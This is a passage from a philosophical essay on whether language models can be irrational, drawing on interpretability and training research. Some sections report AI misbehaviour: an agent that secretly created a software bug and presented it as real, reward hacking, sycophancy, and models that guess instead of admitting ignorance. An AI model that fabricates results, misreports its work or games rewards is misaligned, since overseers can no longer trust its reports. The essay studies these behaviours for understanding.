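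Another of Dennett's examples shows a problem with that claim. A neurosurgeon implants in Tom the false belief that he has an older brother in Cleveland. In one version, someone at a party asks for the brother's name. Tom is baffled, thinks back over his childhood, and gives up the belief. In another version, he can't answer any questions about the brother, but he insists both that he is an only child and that the brother exists. Surgery explains the belief in both versions, but we call Tom irrational only in the second, because he keeps the belief even though it contradicts other things he accepts. We would still call him irrational after learning exactly what the surgeon did.

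### One event under two descriptions

On Davidson's account of the mind, reasons and mechanisms can both explain the same event. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Anomalism*, he held that an action is a bodily movement described in terms of the agent's intention. The same hand movement might be a wave, a swat or, if a muscle twitched, no action at all. Marcia Cavell writes in her introduction to Davidson's essays that he saw mind and body as two schemes of concepts rather than two kinds of thing. On this view, the tram passenger's desire to move the branch is an event in his nervous system, so a physiologist who describes that event has not found a competing cause.

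Whether a movement is an action still depends on how the person's beliefs and desires cause it. Davidson imagined a climber who wants to be rid of an annoying companion on his rope and believes that jiggling the rope would do it. These thoughts so unnerve him that he jiggles the rope by accident. His belief and desire caused the movement and would have made sense of it had it been deliberate, but it was not an action. Davidson doubted that anyone could state a general rule for which causal routes make a movement an action. An engineer would need a similar rule to tell from a circuit diagram alone whether a network's state worked as a reason.

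The philosopher Jaegwon Kim gave the strongest defence of the claim that mechanical explanations exclude reasons. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* quotes his principle, from a 2005 book, that no single event can have more than one sufficient cause at any given time. Suppose that Ed raises his arm to ask a question, and that events in his nervous system are sufficient to raise it. If his wish to ask a question is distinct from those events, then either it does not help cause the movement, or the movement has two sufficient causes, like a death caused by two bullets hitting the heart at the same moment. Such coincidences happen occasionally, but it would be odd if every human action were one. Similarly, if the electrical states of a chip suffice to produce a false citation, a separate belief about the paper's author seems superfluous.

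A follower of Davidson can reply that the wish and the neural event are one event, so there is only one cause. Schlosser, in *Causal Exclusion and Overdetermination*, therefore treats theories that identify the two as needing their own version of the exclusion argument. That version can be about which of the event's properties matter to its effects. If a vandal paints the word "peace" on a brick and throws it through a window, the brick breaks the glass because of its mass and speed, and the word contributes nothing. A belief's content might likewise contribute nothing to what the belief causes. Raymont (2003), in *Kim on Overdetermination, Exclusion and Nonreductive Physicalism*, describes Kim as concluding that if mental features are not themselves physical features, they are irrelevant to what bodies do.

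But a bug in a program also depends on electrical states that are enough to produce the wrong output, and so does the "toxic persona" feature behind the hostile answers. If having sufficient physical causes for an output means that beliefs cause nothing, then bugs and features cause nothing either, and no one could say that a chatbot failed because of a bug rather than because it was irrational. A defender of the argument might reply that the bug in a given machine is just an arrangement of its electrical states, but someone who thinks that machines have beliefs can say the same about a belief. Kim's argument does not rule out this response, because it is directed against the view that mental causes are distinct from physical ones.

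Engineers test whether something is a cause by changing it and checking whether the result changes. The known-answer features in Claude pass this test, even though the states of the chips were enough to produce every word. A belief could pass it too, if researchers found a state of the network that deserved to be called a belief.

Kim also made an exception that bears on Dennett. *Kim on Causal Exclusion* quotes a 1989 passage in which he presents his principle as a plausible constraint on explanation for anyone who does not take a "wholly fictionalist or instrumentalist" view of explanation. An instrumentalist treats a theory as a tool for prediction, not a description of hidden causes. Dennett's early account of belief is close to this, so he can keep the intentional stance without claiming a second cause for anything. Stich has to answer Kim directly because he wanted to strip the instrumentalism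 from Dennett's theory and treat beliefs as real internal causes.

Some philosophers defend the incompatibility on other grounds. Williamson does so in *Mechanism and Rationality* by asking what it takes for two explanations of the same thing to be compatible. But as a general principle, the claim that complete mechanical explanations exclude reasons either applies to humans as much as to machines or rules out the engineers' own explanations along with the beliefs. Neither result helps someone who wants to say that people can be irrational but machines can only break.

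### Irrationality without beliefs

The remaining premise is that something can be irrational only if beliefs and reasons explain it. Even on Davidson's account, this needs rewording, because the young man's wish caused his belief about his calf but was not a reason for it. Something irrational must therefore have mental states among its causes, but those states need not justify it.

Some weaker notions of irrationality don't require beliefs. When Dennett called a chess computer rational in 1971, he meant "nothing more than optimal design" relative to its goals, the rules and the information it had. A program that gives away its queen for nothing falls short of that standard, whether or not it has a mind.

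Another weak notion concerns whether a system's choices fit together. Suppose a trading program will always pay one unit to exchange A for B, B for C, or C for A. If it starts with A, after three trades it holds A again and is three units poorer, and a rival can repeat the cycle until the program has no money left. Economists call this a money pump. Probabilities can fail to fit together in a similar way. If a program gives rain tomorrow a probability of 0.7 and no rain 0.5, and bets accordingly, it will pay 0.70 for a ticket worth 1 if it rains and 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if it doesn't. It spends 1.20 and gets back 1 whether or not it rains.

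These notions have the drawback of making irrationality resemble bad design. A thermostat that heats a hot room has also failed to serve its goal, but few people would call it irrational. The weaker charge is useful only for systems with enough goals and options for their choices to conflict. It also carries less blame, because we can show that the trading program's preferences are indefensible without supposing that it ought to have known better. Machines can certainly be irrational in this sense, and engineers can measure how often they are. The exclusion argument therefore needs the stronger notion, in which the irrational thing has a mental cause.

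### What finding the mechanism can show

An assistant tells a user that the chance of rain at her picnic is 10%, although most weather services put it at 60%. If she complains that the forecast was irrational, someone could respond with at least three different mechanical explanations.

The engineers might find that the assistant read the figure of 60% and that a faulty memory chip then changed the 6 to a 1. This explanation *replaces* the charge of irrationality, because the change didn't depend on anything the assistant had worked out. The explanation that the man had a lesion likewise replaced the psychoanalyst's theory about why he never said "father".

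They might instead find that the assistant expects better ratings for cheerful forecasts, and that this expectation lowers its stored estimate of the chance of rain, much as the bonus raised the delivery robot's estimate of the chance that the bridge was open. This explanation would show how the irrationality is *realised*, and it would strengthen the case that the assistant is irrational. Similarly, a physiologist could trace every step from the young man's wish to his belief about his calf without showing that the belief was reasonable.

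Or they might find that the assistant had one second to reply, could consult only one weather service, and chose the one with the best record, which happened to forecast 10%. This explanation rebuts the charge of irrationality, because the assistant reached its forecast sensibly even though the forecast was wrong.

All three explanations are mechanical, and the engineers could make each as complete as they liked. Whether the assistant was irrational depends on the kind of cause they find and how that cause relates to the assistant's information and goals.

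### Making the best of limited resources

The hurried assistant is an example of resource rationality. On this approach, we judge a way of thinking by whether it makes the best use of limited time, memory and information, and not by whether it always reaches the ideal answer. It applies the idea of bounded optimality, which Russell described for programs, to thinking in general. If $h$ is a method the system could use, the best method is the one that maximises

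$$E[U(h)] - C(h)$$

where $E[U(h)]$ is the expected value of the results and $C(h)$ is the cost of running the method.

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and each second of computation subtracts 0.01. A quick rule takes one second and is right 90% of the time, so its expected score is 0.90 − 0.01 = 0.89. A full search takes twenty seconds and is right 99% of the time, so its expected score is 0.99 − 0.20 = 0.79. A resource-rational system therefore uses the quick rule, even though it gets one question in ten wrong. If each second subtracts only 0.001, the expected scores are 0.899 for the quick rule and 0.97 for the search, and a system that still used the quick rule would not be resource-rational.

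Appeals to limited resources can excuse a great many errors, perhaps too many. Anyone who can decide a system's limits after seeing its behaviour can make nearly any behaviour look optimal. For example, language models break down when they keep repeating "poem", and one could excuse this as a side effect of a shortcut that saves resources, since hardly anyone writes such text. But the patch that Yona and colleagues designed suggests that a better method was available and needed few extra resources. An appeal to limited resources therefore needs independent evidence of the system's limits and of what else it could have done within them.

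### Why guessing pays on tests

Incentives can make an error sensible, just as limits can. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use this idea in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* to explain why models invent facts. They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because his birthday is in autumn.

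Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation concerns pretraining. No one can work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, and 364 wrong dates look as plausible as the right one, so a model can only learn it from the training text. The researchers adapted a method of Turing's for estimating how often something not yet seen will turn up, which uses the share of observations that have occurred exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect a pretrained model to invent at least about 20% of the birthdays it gives, even if the text contains no errors.

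Later training could teach the model to admit ignorance, but most tests of language models discourage this. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If the model's best answer has a probability $p$ of being right, guessing scores $p$ points on average. That is better than declining to answer whenever $p$ is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where $p$ is 1/365. Kalai and colleagues examined ten well-known tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

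They propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. The expected score for answering is then

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only if $p$ is greater than $t$. At a threshold of 0.75 a wrong answer costs 3 points. (The 2025 paper prints 2 at this point, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 60% confident would expect 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points from answering, so it should decline. At 90% confidence it would expect 0.9 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.6 and should answer. Under the usual scoring, it should answer in both cases.

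A student who guesses when she is unsure because she knows how the examiner marks is behaving rationally, but it is less clear that a model that guesses is. Training that rewards guesses will produce a model that guesses, whether or not anything inside the model represents the marking scheme. Natural selection likewise explains why the wasp inspects her burrow without implying that she has thought about parasites or cave-ins. Much of the incentive also acts on developers rather than on the model. OpenAI's research summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, states that tests encourage guessing but do not directly cause hallucinations. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, illustrate the pressure with two OpenAI models. On a set of factual questions, o4-mini answered nearly everything and got slightly more right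 than GPT-5-mini, but it was wrong more than three-quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would have preferred o4-mini.

For a user who asks for a birthday, a false date is usually worse than no date. She is like a stranger asking a student the way to the station, not an examiner marking his paper. If the student has learned to bluff in exams, we can understand why he bluffs here too, but the exam's marking scheme gives him no reason to send her the wrong way.

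One can test whether a system follows its incentives or has only been shaped by them by changing the incentives and telling the system about the change. Kalai and colleagues (2026) did this with four models released in 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They asked each model 4,326 factual questions and stated how much credit it would get for declining to answer. All four declined more often as the credit rose, so they were not just repeating a fixed habit. But they did not decline often enough. When declining earned 0.75 or 0.9 points, every model scored lower on average than it would have by never answering. At 0.75, this means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers each model chose to give were right.

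The researchers had each model answer twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. At a threshold of 0.5, this simple check raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Its second answers evidently contained information about the reliability of its first ones that the model had not used when it answered only once.

The scoring rule explains why training produces models that guess, and the models respond to a new rule to some extent, but their guessing is not rational by the standard they were given. A model can fall short of that standard in two ways. If it puts its chances of being right at 80% when they are really 60%, it has misjudged itself, and answering is sensible given its own estimate. If it correctly puts its chances at 60%, is given the 75% rule and answers anyway, it is closer to the man on the tram. Both models get the same score, so to tell them apart researchers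 would need a measure of confidence that does not depend on whether the model chose to answer.

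## Finding beliefs and reasons inside a model

A measure of a model's confidence that doesn't depend on its answers would have to come from its internal activity. Economists can find out which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting her choose which one will earn her a dollar if it happens, but a language model can't receive money and may have no use for it. Although researchers can read every number in the network, they still have to decide which numbers, if any, amount to a belief.

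### What a belief would have to do

Herrmann and Levinstein's *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes looking for an internal state that marks a sentence as true or false, or with some degree of confidence. The model would then use this state to work out what to write. Sceptics object that a model trained only to predict text can't have such a state. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses the goal of training with the means a model learns for reaching it. Evolution selected for reproduction, yet people track the truth about many things because doing so helped their ancestors reproduce.

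They set out four criteria, all of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use.

A state is accurate if it usually marks true sentences as true on subjects the model should know about. An inaccurate state could not help explain why the model does well. Researchers can test accuracy only on settled facts, where truth is correlated with other properties, such as being easy to verify online. A probe trained on such facts may detect one of those properties instead of truth.

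In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes scored well on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France" and "Penguins can fly", but none of the test sentences contained a negation. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Penguins cannot fly", the probes' accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about the same as guessing on a balanced set. Training the probes on some other negated sentences did not solve the problem. Adding "not" to a sentence would reverse the output of a probe that detected truth, so these probes were evidently detecting something else.

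Coherence requires the state to follow the rules of logic and probability. It should treat "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" alike, and the probabilities it gives to a sentence and its negation should add up to 1. If a probe reads 0.9 for "Paris is in France" and 0.7 for "Paris is not in France", it is unclear what the model believes. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the facts. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way contains an even number of stars, but the probabilities for "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. Coherence is not enough, though, because a consistent work of fiction would pass the test too. Levinstein and Herrmann found that probes trained mainly for coherence also failed when sentences were rephrased with negations.

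Uniformity means that one method of reading the state works for every subject, whether cities, numbers or plants. Without it, we could not use a probe trained on settled facts to learn what a model believes about an open question. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found in 2023 that the direction separating true statements from false ones could differ even between positive and negative statements about cities. Herrmann and Levinstein take this as weak evidence against uniformity, but add that a model without a uniform state might still track the truth one subject at a time.

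The criterion of use requires the state to influence what the model writes in the way a belief would. Suppose a model recommends taking an umbrella in the rain rather than a newspaper, and researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, the state was probably functioning as a belief. The test is harder to apply in general because a belief's effects depend on the model's aims. A deceptive model needs true beliefs as much as an honest one does, but will write something different.

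These criteria make irrational beliefs hard to find. Suppose a probe marks both "the bridge is open" and "the bridge is not open" as true. The model may hold contradictory beliefs, or the probe may be reading something other than belief, as with the penguins. The best way to tell is to validate the probe on settled facts, including negated ones, and then check whether both states guide behaviour. If a robot plans a route over the bridge while warning other robots to avoid it, it is more likely to hold contradictory beliefs. Herrmann and Levinstein likewise recommend starting with true beliefs and looking for systematically false ones only once the method is reliable. Davidson thought we have to interpret people in much the same order.

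A reliable probe could also distinguish ignorance from a failure to use knowledge. Hadas Orgad and colleagues reported in 2024 that a model's internal activity can encode the right answer to a question even when the model consistently answers wrongly. But their probes for detecting errors did not transfer reliably from one dataset to another, so they lacked uniformity. Information that the model never uses is also not a belief, so the finding does not show that the model knew better in the sense akrasia requires.

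It is even harder to tell from a model's activity whether the model reached a right answer by sound reasoning. In *AIMO Interpretability Challenge*, Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues (2026) invite researchers to predict whether a model that solves an olympiad mathematics problem would also solve altered versions of it. In preliminary tests on one model, a simple probe was right 58% of the time (±7.5 points), compared with 50% for guessing. A method based on the model's confidence during its reasoning reached 69% (±10 points).

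### Concepts, beliefs and goals

Explaining what a model does by its reasons requires knowing both its beliefs and its goals, and even a perfect truth probe would not reveal its goals. The philosopher David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, argues that researchers should try to explain models in terms of propositional attitudes, such as believing a proposition, wanting it, supposing it or giving it a probability. A proposition is what a sentence states, such as that it is hot outside.

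Most features that researchers have found stand for concepts, which are only parts of propositions. Chalmers points out that if the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the model could be representing either "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even identifying the whole proposition would not show whether the system believes it or has it as a goal. A system that represents an earthquake may believe that one has happened or may be aiming to cause one.

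Chalmers's long-term goal is a thought log, a running list of a system's most relevant attitudes. The log of a chess program might record the goal of winning, then a judgement, held with 80% confidence, that a certain queen move will win, then the goal of making that move. A fuller version would also record which earlier attitudes contributed to later ones. For a wishful delivery robot, it would show that the robot's desire for the bonus contributed to its belief that the bridge is open. Someone would still have to judge that the desire is no evidence for the belief. Nobody can yet build such a log, and Chalmers expects the work to take decades.

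To find beliefs inside a model, researchers need a theory of what makes a state represent one thing and not another. Many theories rely on information, use or both. If information determines what a state represents, a state represents cats when it reliably occurs in the presence of cats. If use does, the state represents cats when it drives behaviour directed at cats. Chalmers thinks information works well for perception and less well for abstract concepts such as democracy, while use handles abstract concepts better but often leaves several interpretations open. Probes draw on information, and interventions such as steering draw on use.

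One experiment that Chalmers discusses satisfies both principles. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network to play the board game Othello and used probes to read the positions of the pieces from its activity. They then changed the state corresponding to a black piece on one square so that it corresponded to a white piece, and the network made moves that suited the altered board. The state therefore carried information about a definite proposition, and the network used that information to choose its moves.

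Othello has a small board, and the experimenters always knew the true position. In less artificial settings, researchers often don't know the true state, and they would have to train a separate probe for every proposition. A 2024 method by Jiahai Feng and colleagues needs fewer probes because it detects names and countries separately, then works out which belong together to produce propositions such as "Greg lives in Italy". It still works only for kinds of fact chosen in advance. None of these probes detects a system's goals, and Chalmers sees no obvious way to make them do so without independent information about what the goals are.

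Some philosophers will object that a language model can't have beliefs or desires because it has no mind. Chalmers proposes avoiding this dispute by using a less demanding notion, generalised propositional attitudes. A thermostat has these, since it represents the temperature as 60 degrees and aims at 70. This is a sensible way to proceed with the research, but it makes irrationality too easy to find. Imagine a thermostat wired so that its target pushes up its reading. Its goal would then cause a representation without being evidence for it, as in wishful thinking, yet most people would call the device badly wired rather than irrational. Cherniak's condition explains this judgement, because an irrational belief needs a background of sensible thought, and a thermostat draws no useful inferences from its reading.

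### Words a model is ready to say

A large study from Anthropic may have found states with more of that background. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for internal states that a model could put into words, whether or not it was about to do so. They measured how a small change at one point in the network tends to affect what the model writes from then on:

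$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right]$$

Here $h_{\ell,t}$ is the residual stream in layer $\ell$ at position $t$, and $h_{\text{final},t'}$ is the stream in the last layer at the same or a later position $t'$. The derivative measures how a small change in the first affects the second. Averaging over positions and a thousand texts removes effects specific to any one of them. Multiplying a piece of activity by $J_\ell$ and applying the model's usual last step ranks words by how strongly that activity generally disposes the model to say them.

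The lists often contain words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appeared in the middle layers. When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, 21 topped the list first, then 42, and finally 49, the order in which one would calculate them.

Gurnee and colleagues tested whether the model used these states by swapping one word's direction for another's. When they replaced "spider" with "ant", the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. On 50 questions with an unstated intermediate step, such swaps produced the answer that fitted the new word in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swapping the intermediate words took effect in earlier layers than swapping the answers did, so the model seems to use the animal to find the number rather than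 getting "6" directly from the direction for "ant".

Another experiment compared the states with the rest of the network's activity. The researchers represented each intermediate step by the model's average activity on texts that implied it, then split this activity into a part made up of at most 25 word directions and a remainder. The word-direction part accounted for only about 10–15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected on 61% of 90 questions. Swapping the remainder did so on 28%, and on 6% when the researchers stopped it from reactivating the word directions.

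A model can use the same internal state to answer different questions. When the researchers replaced "France" with "China" inside the model, its answers about the capital, the language and the continent all changed to match. Across 16 kinds of question, such replacements succeeded in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the strength of the replacement. Many of the failures occurred when the original word had been only weakly active.

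Much of what a model does bypasses these states. When asked about a Spanish passage, the model named its language and a famous author who wrote in it, García Márquez. After the researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in these states, the model called the passage French and named Victor Hugo instead, but it still continued the text in fluent Spanish. When the researchers suppressed the ten most active word directions at every position, the model could still classify a text's sentiment and answer multiple-choice questions. However, its accuracy on questions with an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero at the strongest setting.

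### Are these the model's reasons?

These states meet the criterion of use better than the states that truth probes detect, since researchers have shown what depends on them across many tasks. They also have some of the influence on other thinking that Cherniak required of beliefs. If a language model has reasons, they are more likely to be found among these states than among states that affect only the next word.

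Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write reflections on its principles when someone interrupted a task and asked for them. They then tested it, without interruption, on transcripts in which an agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. The model had to write a progress report. On a scale from 0 (admitting the fabrication) to 1 (presenting the bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 before training to 0.07 after. Words such as "ethical" and "honestly" had become more active inside the model. When the researchers suppressed 176 such words, the score rose to 0.22. Suppressing them in the model before this training made no difference.

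The method recovers a collection of words, not propositions. As Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge, finding "spider", "legs" and "eight" together does not show how the model relates them. Likewise, finding an active "honest" does not show that the trained model was honest because it thought it ought to be. The word could belong to the thought that it should be honest or to the thought that someone is checking whether it is, and these would be different reasons. The criteria of accuracy and coherence don't apply to a single word, because it is neither true nor false. The states are therefore better candidates for parts of reasons than for whole ones.

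They are not the only states with content, either. A model that continues text with lines of a fixed width has to keep track of how long each line is. No number appeared among the ready words while it did this. When the model was asked for the length of a line, numbers did appear, and it answered 46. Exchanging the forties for the sixties changed its answer to 65. The same exchange did not affect where it broke lines when continuing the text. The count that guides line breaks carries information and has a use, so it represents something on either of the principles Chalmers describes, but it does not influence the rest of the model's work.

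The experiment in which a model called a Spanish passage French while continuing it in Spanish shows that what a model reports and what it does can depend on different states. This is one thing that Davidson's divided mind would need. The comparison is limited, because the researchers produced the conflict themselves and the process that writes fluent Spanish may involve no judgement about which language it is.

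A model may also be able to report a state without knowing how it arrived at it. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

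Anthropic invited the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache to comment on the later study. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues (2026) mention choice blindness, in which people give reasons for a choice they did not make. Dehaene and Naccache think the words the model has ready to say may likewise give it only limited access to its own processing, though they say the evidence is still insufficient.

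The two arithmetic studies are compatible. The model may be able to report the intermediate results 21 and 42 even if it can't report how it gets 21 from 4 and 17. Similarly, people can usually list the steps of a long sum but can't say how their brains produce 15 from 6 and 9. The model is mistaken about itself when it says it carried the 1. The mistake would be irrational only if the model also had evidence, by its own standards, that it had not added that way.

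Most of this evidence comes from Anthropic's experiments on its own models. Neel Nanda, who leads a team at Google DeepMind that studies language models, independently replicated some of the findings on an open-weight model. The method can name only concepts that correspond to a single token, so "prompt injection" appears as two separate words. Some of its lists also make no sense to the researchers.

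### Several explanations of one network

All of these experiments depend on someone deciding what a state means. In a 2024 study of Claude 3 Sonnet that Chalmers discusses, researchers used a sparse autoencoder with 34 million units. Claude itself interpreted the units, and just under half seemed interpretable. One became active when the model was sycophantic. Chalmers observes that a system can flatter people without having the concept of flattery, so the unit might mark a concept, a goal or merely a tendency in behaviour. It would be part of the model's reason for flattering someone only if it marks a goal. The same question applies to features that researchers name after emotions.

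Two good interpretations can also fit the same network. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained small networks on logical functions and listed all the possible explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour, and that one circuit could have several interpretations.

A network with two internal units illustrates the second problem. It has inputs $a$ and $b$, each 0 or 1. Unit $u$ is 1 if at least one input is 1, unit $v$ is 1 if both are, and the output is $u - v$.

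| $a$ | $b$ | $u$ | $v$ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

One engineer says $u$ means "either", $v$ means "both", and the network checks for either but not both. Another says the two units keep a tally of the inputs and the network checks whether the tally is odd. Forcing $v$ to 0 makes the network output 1 for two active inputs. Both engineers expected this, the first because the network can no longer detect "both" and the second because the tally now stops at one. Interventions on the units cannot settle their disagreement.

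A new situation might distinguish the two engineers' explanations. If someone connects a third input in the same way and all three are active, $u$ and $v$ are both 1 and the output is 0. A network that checked whether the number of active inputs was odd should output 1. The second engineer could reply that the tally only goes up to two, but she would then need other evidence that it is a tally.

Cases like this support Williams and colleagues' argument that interpretability researchers should work with philosophers. They recommend studying both a network's internals and how its behaviour breaks down in unusual cases, such as the third input. They point out that philosophers have long debated what makes a state represent cats rather than cat-shaped things. They also argue that the finer features found by a larger autoencoder aren't necessarily truer than the coarser ones, because different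 ways of dividing up a network can suit different purposes.

Their pluralism is reasonable for an engineer who wants to predict or control a model. It works less well for someone who wants to know whether the model is irrational, because two interpretations can lead to opposite answers. In the wishful delivery robot, the bonus raised a stored number from 30% to 80%. If the number represents the chance that the bridge is open, the robot is irrational. If it represents how attractive the route is, the bonus ought to raise it, and the robot has done nothing wrong so far.

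Engineers could test this by checking how the number affects the robot's other behavior. For example, they could ask the robot to advise another robot that will get no bonus. If the first robot still puts the chance of an open bridge at 80%, the number is working as a belief about the bridge. If it advises taking the tunnel because the bridge is probably closed, they should look elsewhere in the robot for its belief about the bridge.

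## A model that computes one answer and writes another

During training, Claude Opus 4.6 repeatedly worked out the right answer to a geometry problem, wrote a different one, and complained that it had done so. Anthropic calls this behaviour answer thrashing. It is similar to the invented example of a robot that writes that the tunnel is the better route and then drives to the bridge. It looks more like akrasia than a false citation or a garbled sentence does.

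### The triangle problem

The model had to find the area $S$ of a triangle. It reached the equation $-\tfrac{1}{2}S = -12$ and wrote that $S$ was 48. It then checked the multiplication, got 24 and accepted that answer, but in the next line it gave 48 square centimetres as its final answer. It wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident, switched to capital letters, apologised, and gave 48 again. It suggested that a demon had possessed it, and later that its fingers were possessed. Its final response correctly derived 24 and then gave 48 as the result.

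The correct answer was 24, but Anthropic's scoring label for this problem wrongly listed 48, so training had rewarded the model for writing 48. Anthropic often found thrashing on problems with wrong labels, and had also seen it in Claude Opus 4.5. Anthropic did not see such distress when people used Opus 4.6 in ordinary pilot tests, and does not expect it to be common outside training.

Anthropic also used an attribution graph to trace the answer "48" back to a feature that the researchers called "say 48", which was active during the problem statement, before the model had calculated anything. They then applied an activation oracle to a token in the problem statement, and its description mentioned a classic geometry problem with a standard answer of 48. Anthropic took this as support for its view that the model had memorised the wrong answer, and that this memory conflicted with the model's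 correct reasoning.

This internal evidence comes from a single transcript, and both methods can mislead. A "say 48" feature might activate simply because 48 appears in the problem, and outsiders can't check whether it does because Anthropic did not publish the problem. Anthropic also did not report suppressing the feature to see whether the answer changed to 24. The wrong label still makes the explanation more credible, because it is independent of both methods and contains the same number.

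### Thrashing and indecision in later models

Anthropic saw thrashing again while training Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable model that it released only to selected partners in April 2026. It estimated that thrashing occurred in about 0.01% of training transcripts, around 70% less often than with Opus 4.6. That implies a rate of about 0.03% for Opus 4.6, or one transcript in 3,000. Mythos Preview usually recovered and gave the right answer, but occasionally it gave up and submitted an empty answer, such as an empty list.

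Mythos Preview thrashed over variable names in code as well as numerical answers, so wrongly labelled answers could not be the only cause. Anthropic now suggests that any memorised sequence may produce the behaviour. If a certain name nearly always follows certain lines of code, the model may keep writing it in a program that needs a different one.

A model can also waver because both answers have merit. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, switched answers 30 times on a probability problem with two defensible answers, 1/3 and 2/5. It noted that 2/5 used more of the information in the problem, while 1/3 made the problem better posed. Anthropic classes this as sustained uncertainty, in which a model commits to an answer and then reverses itself at least ten times. The rate of sustained uncertainty never exceeded 4% in the samples from Opus 5's later training, whereas for its predecessor,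 Opus 4.8, it had exceeded 10% early on. The Opus 5 transcript is as agitated as the one about the triangle, and it received the highest possible score for distress. But Opus 5 had an argument for each answer, while nothing in the published excerpts from the triangle transcript supports 48.

Agitation and indecision can also occur separately. While monitoring the training of Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic found sudden outbursts of frustration, often with swearing, but no unusual amount of uncertainty. It wrote in June 2026 that it was still unsure of the root cause. In September it reported that Mythos 5.1 expressed distress in training slightly less often than other recent models. These later measurements cover distress and indecision, so we cannot tell from them whether thrashing itself has become rarer.

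### Features named after emotions

Several features that were active when Opus 4.6 thrashed have emotional names. One represented panic and anxiety, another self-deprecating admissions of having misspoken or mistyped, and a third frustration. These names do not show that the model feels anything.

The panic feature is also active outside thrashing. Anthropic estimated that it was active in about 0.5% of reinforcement learning episodes (single attempts at a training task). Many of these were long chains of reasoning in which the model expressed no distress. If about 0.03% of transcripts contained thrashing, at most one in fifteen of the episodes with an active panic feature could have involved it. The frustration feature was also active when every method the model tried on an integral led back to the same integral. The model wrote "ANOTHER TAUTOLOGY!!" and then remarked that this was amazing.

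Anthropic averaged Mythos Preview's internal activity over 40 cases of thrashing. Activity along directions labelled "stubborn", "obstinate" and "outraged" rose sharply when the model first gave the wrong answer, stayed high, and returned to normal when it recovered. Directions labelled "safe", "content" and "calm" showed the reverse pattern. The timing suggests that the error set off the emotional activity, not the other way round, although the activity could have prolonged the loop.

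Other kinds of failure produce similar activity. When a software tool that Mythos Preview needed returned no output, the model made 847 attempts to work around the problem, and activity along the "desperate" direction gradually increased. In some cases, activity along such directions rose before reward hacking, in which the model earns a reward without doing what the task was meant to require. To learn whether this activity contributes to thrashing, researchers would have to suppress it and see whether the model recovers sooner.

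### A slip or a memorised habit

The model described the error as a slip when it wrote that it kept writing 48 by accident. Someone who says "Tuesday" instead of "Thursday" usually gets it right after noticing the mistake. If the model had slipped in this way, we would expect its errors to vary and its corrections to last. But it kept returning to 48, even after correcting itself several times. A slip would also not explain why a "say 48" feature was active before the calculation began.

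A memorised habit explains these facts better. A driver who means to go to the shop may turn towards her office because she takes that road every morning. Similarly, the model may have written 48 because training had rewarded that answer to the problem. This would also explain the thrashing over variable names, and why ordinary users rarely see the behaviour, since few will ask a question to which the model has memorised a wrong answer.

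A small calculation shows how a habit could defeat a correct derivation again and again. Suppose that 24 and 48 are the only plausible next numbers and that the model gives them scores $s_{24}$ and $s_{48}$. The probability that it writes 48 is then

$$P(48) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,s_{24} - s_{48}}}$$

Directly after "(−12)(−2) =", the multiplication strongly supports 24. If the scores are 5 for 24 and 2 for 48, the model writes 48 about 5% of the time. The context after "the final answer is" resembles the one where training rewarded 48, so the scores there might be 3 for 24 and 4 for 48, and the model would write 48 about 73% of the time. It would usually write 24 in the calculation and 48 as the final answer, without comparing the two.

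These scores are invented, and nobody has published the real ones. The transcript fits the pattern only roughly, because the first 48 came directly after the equation and some of the announcements gave 24.

### Whether the model acted against its judgement

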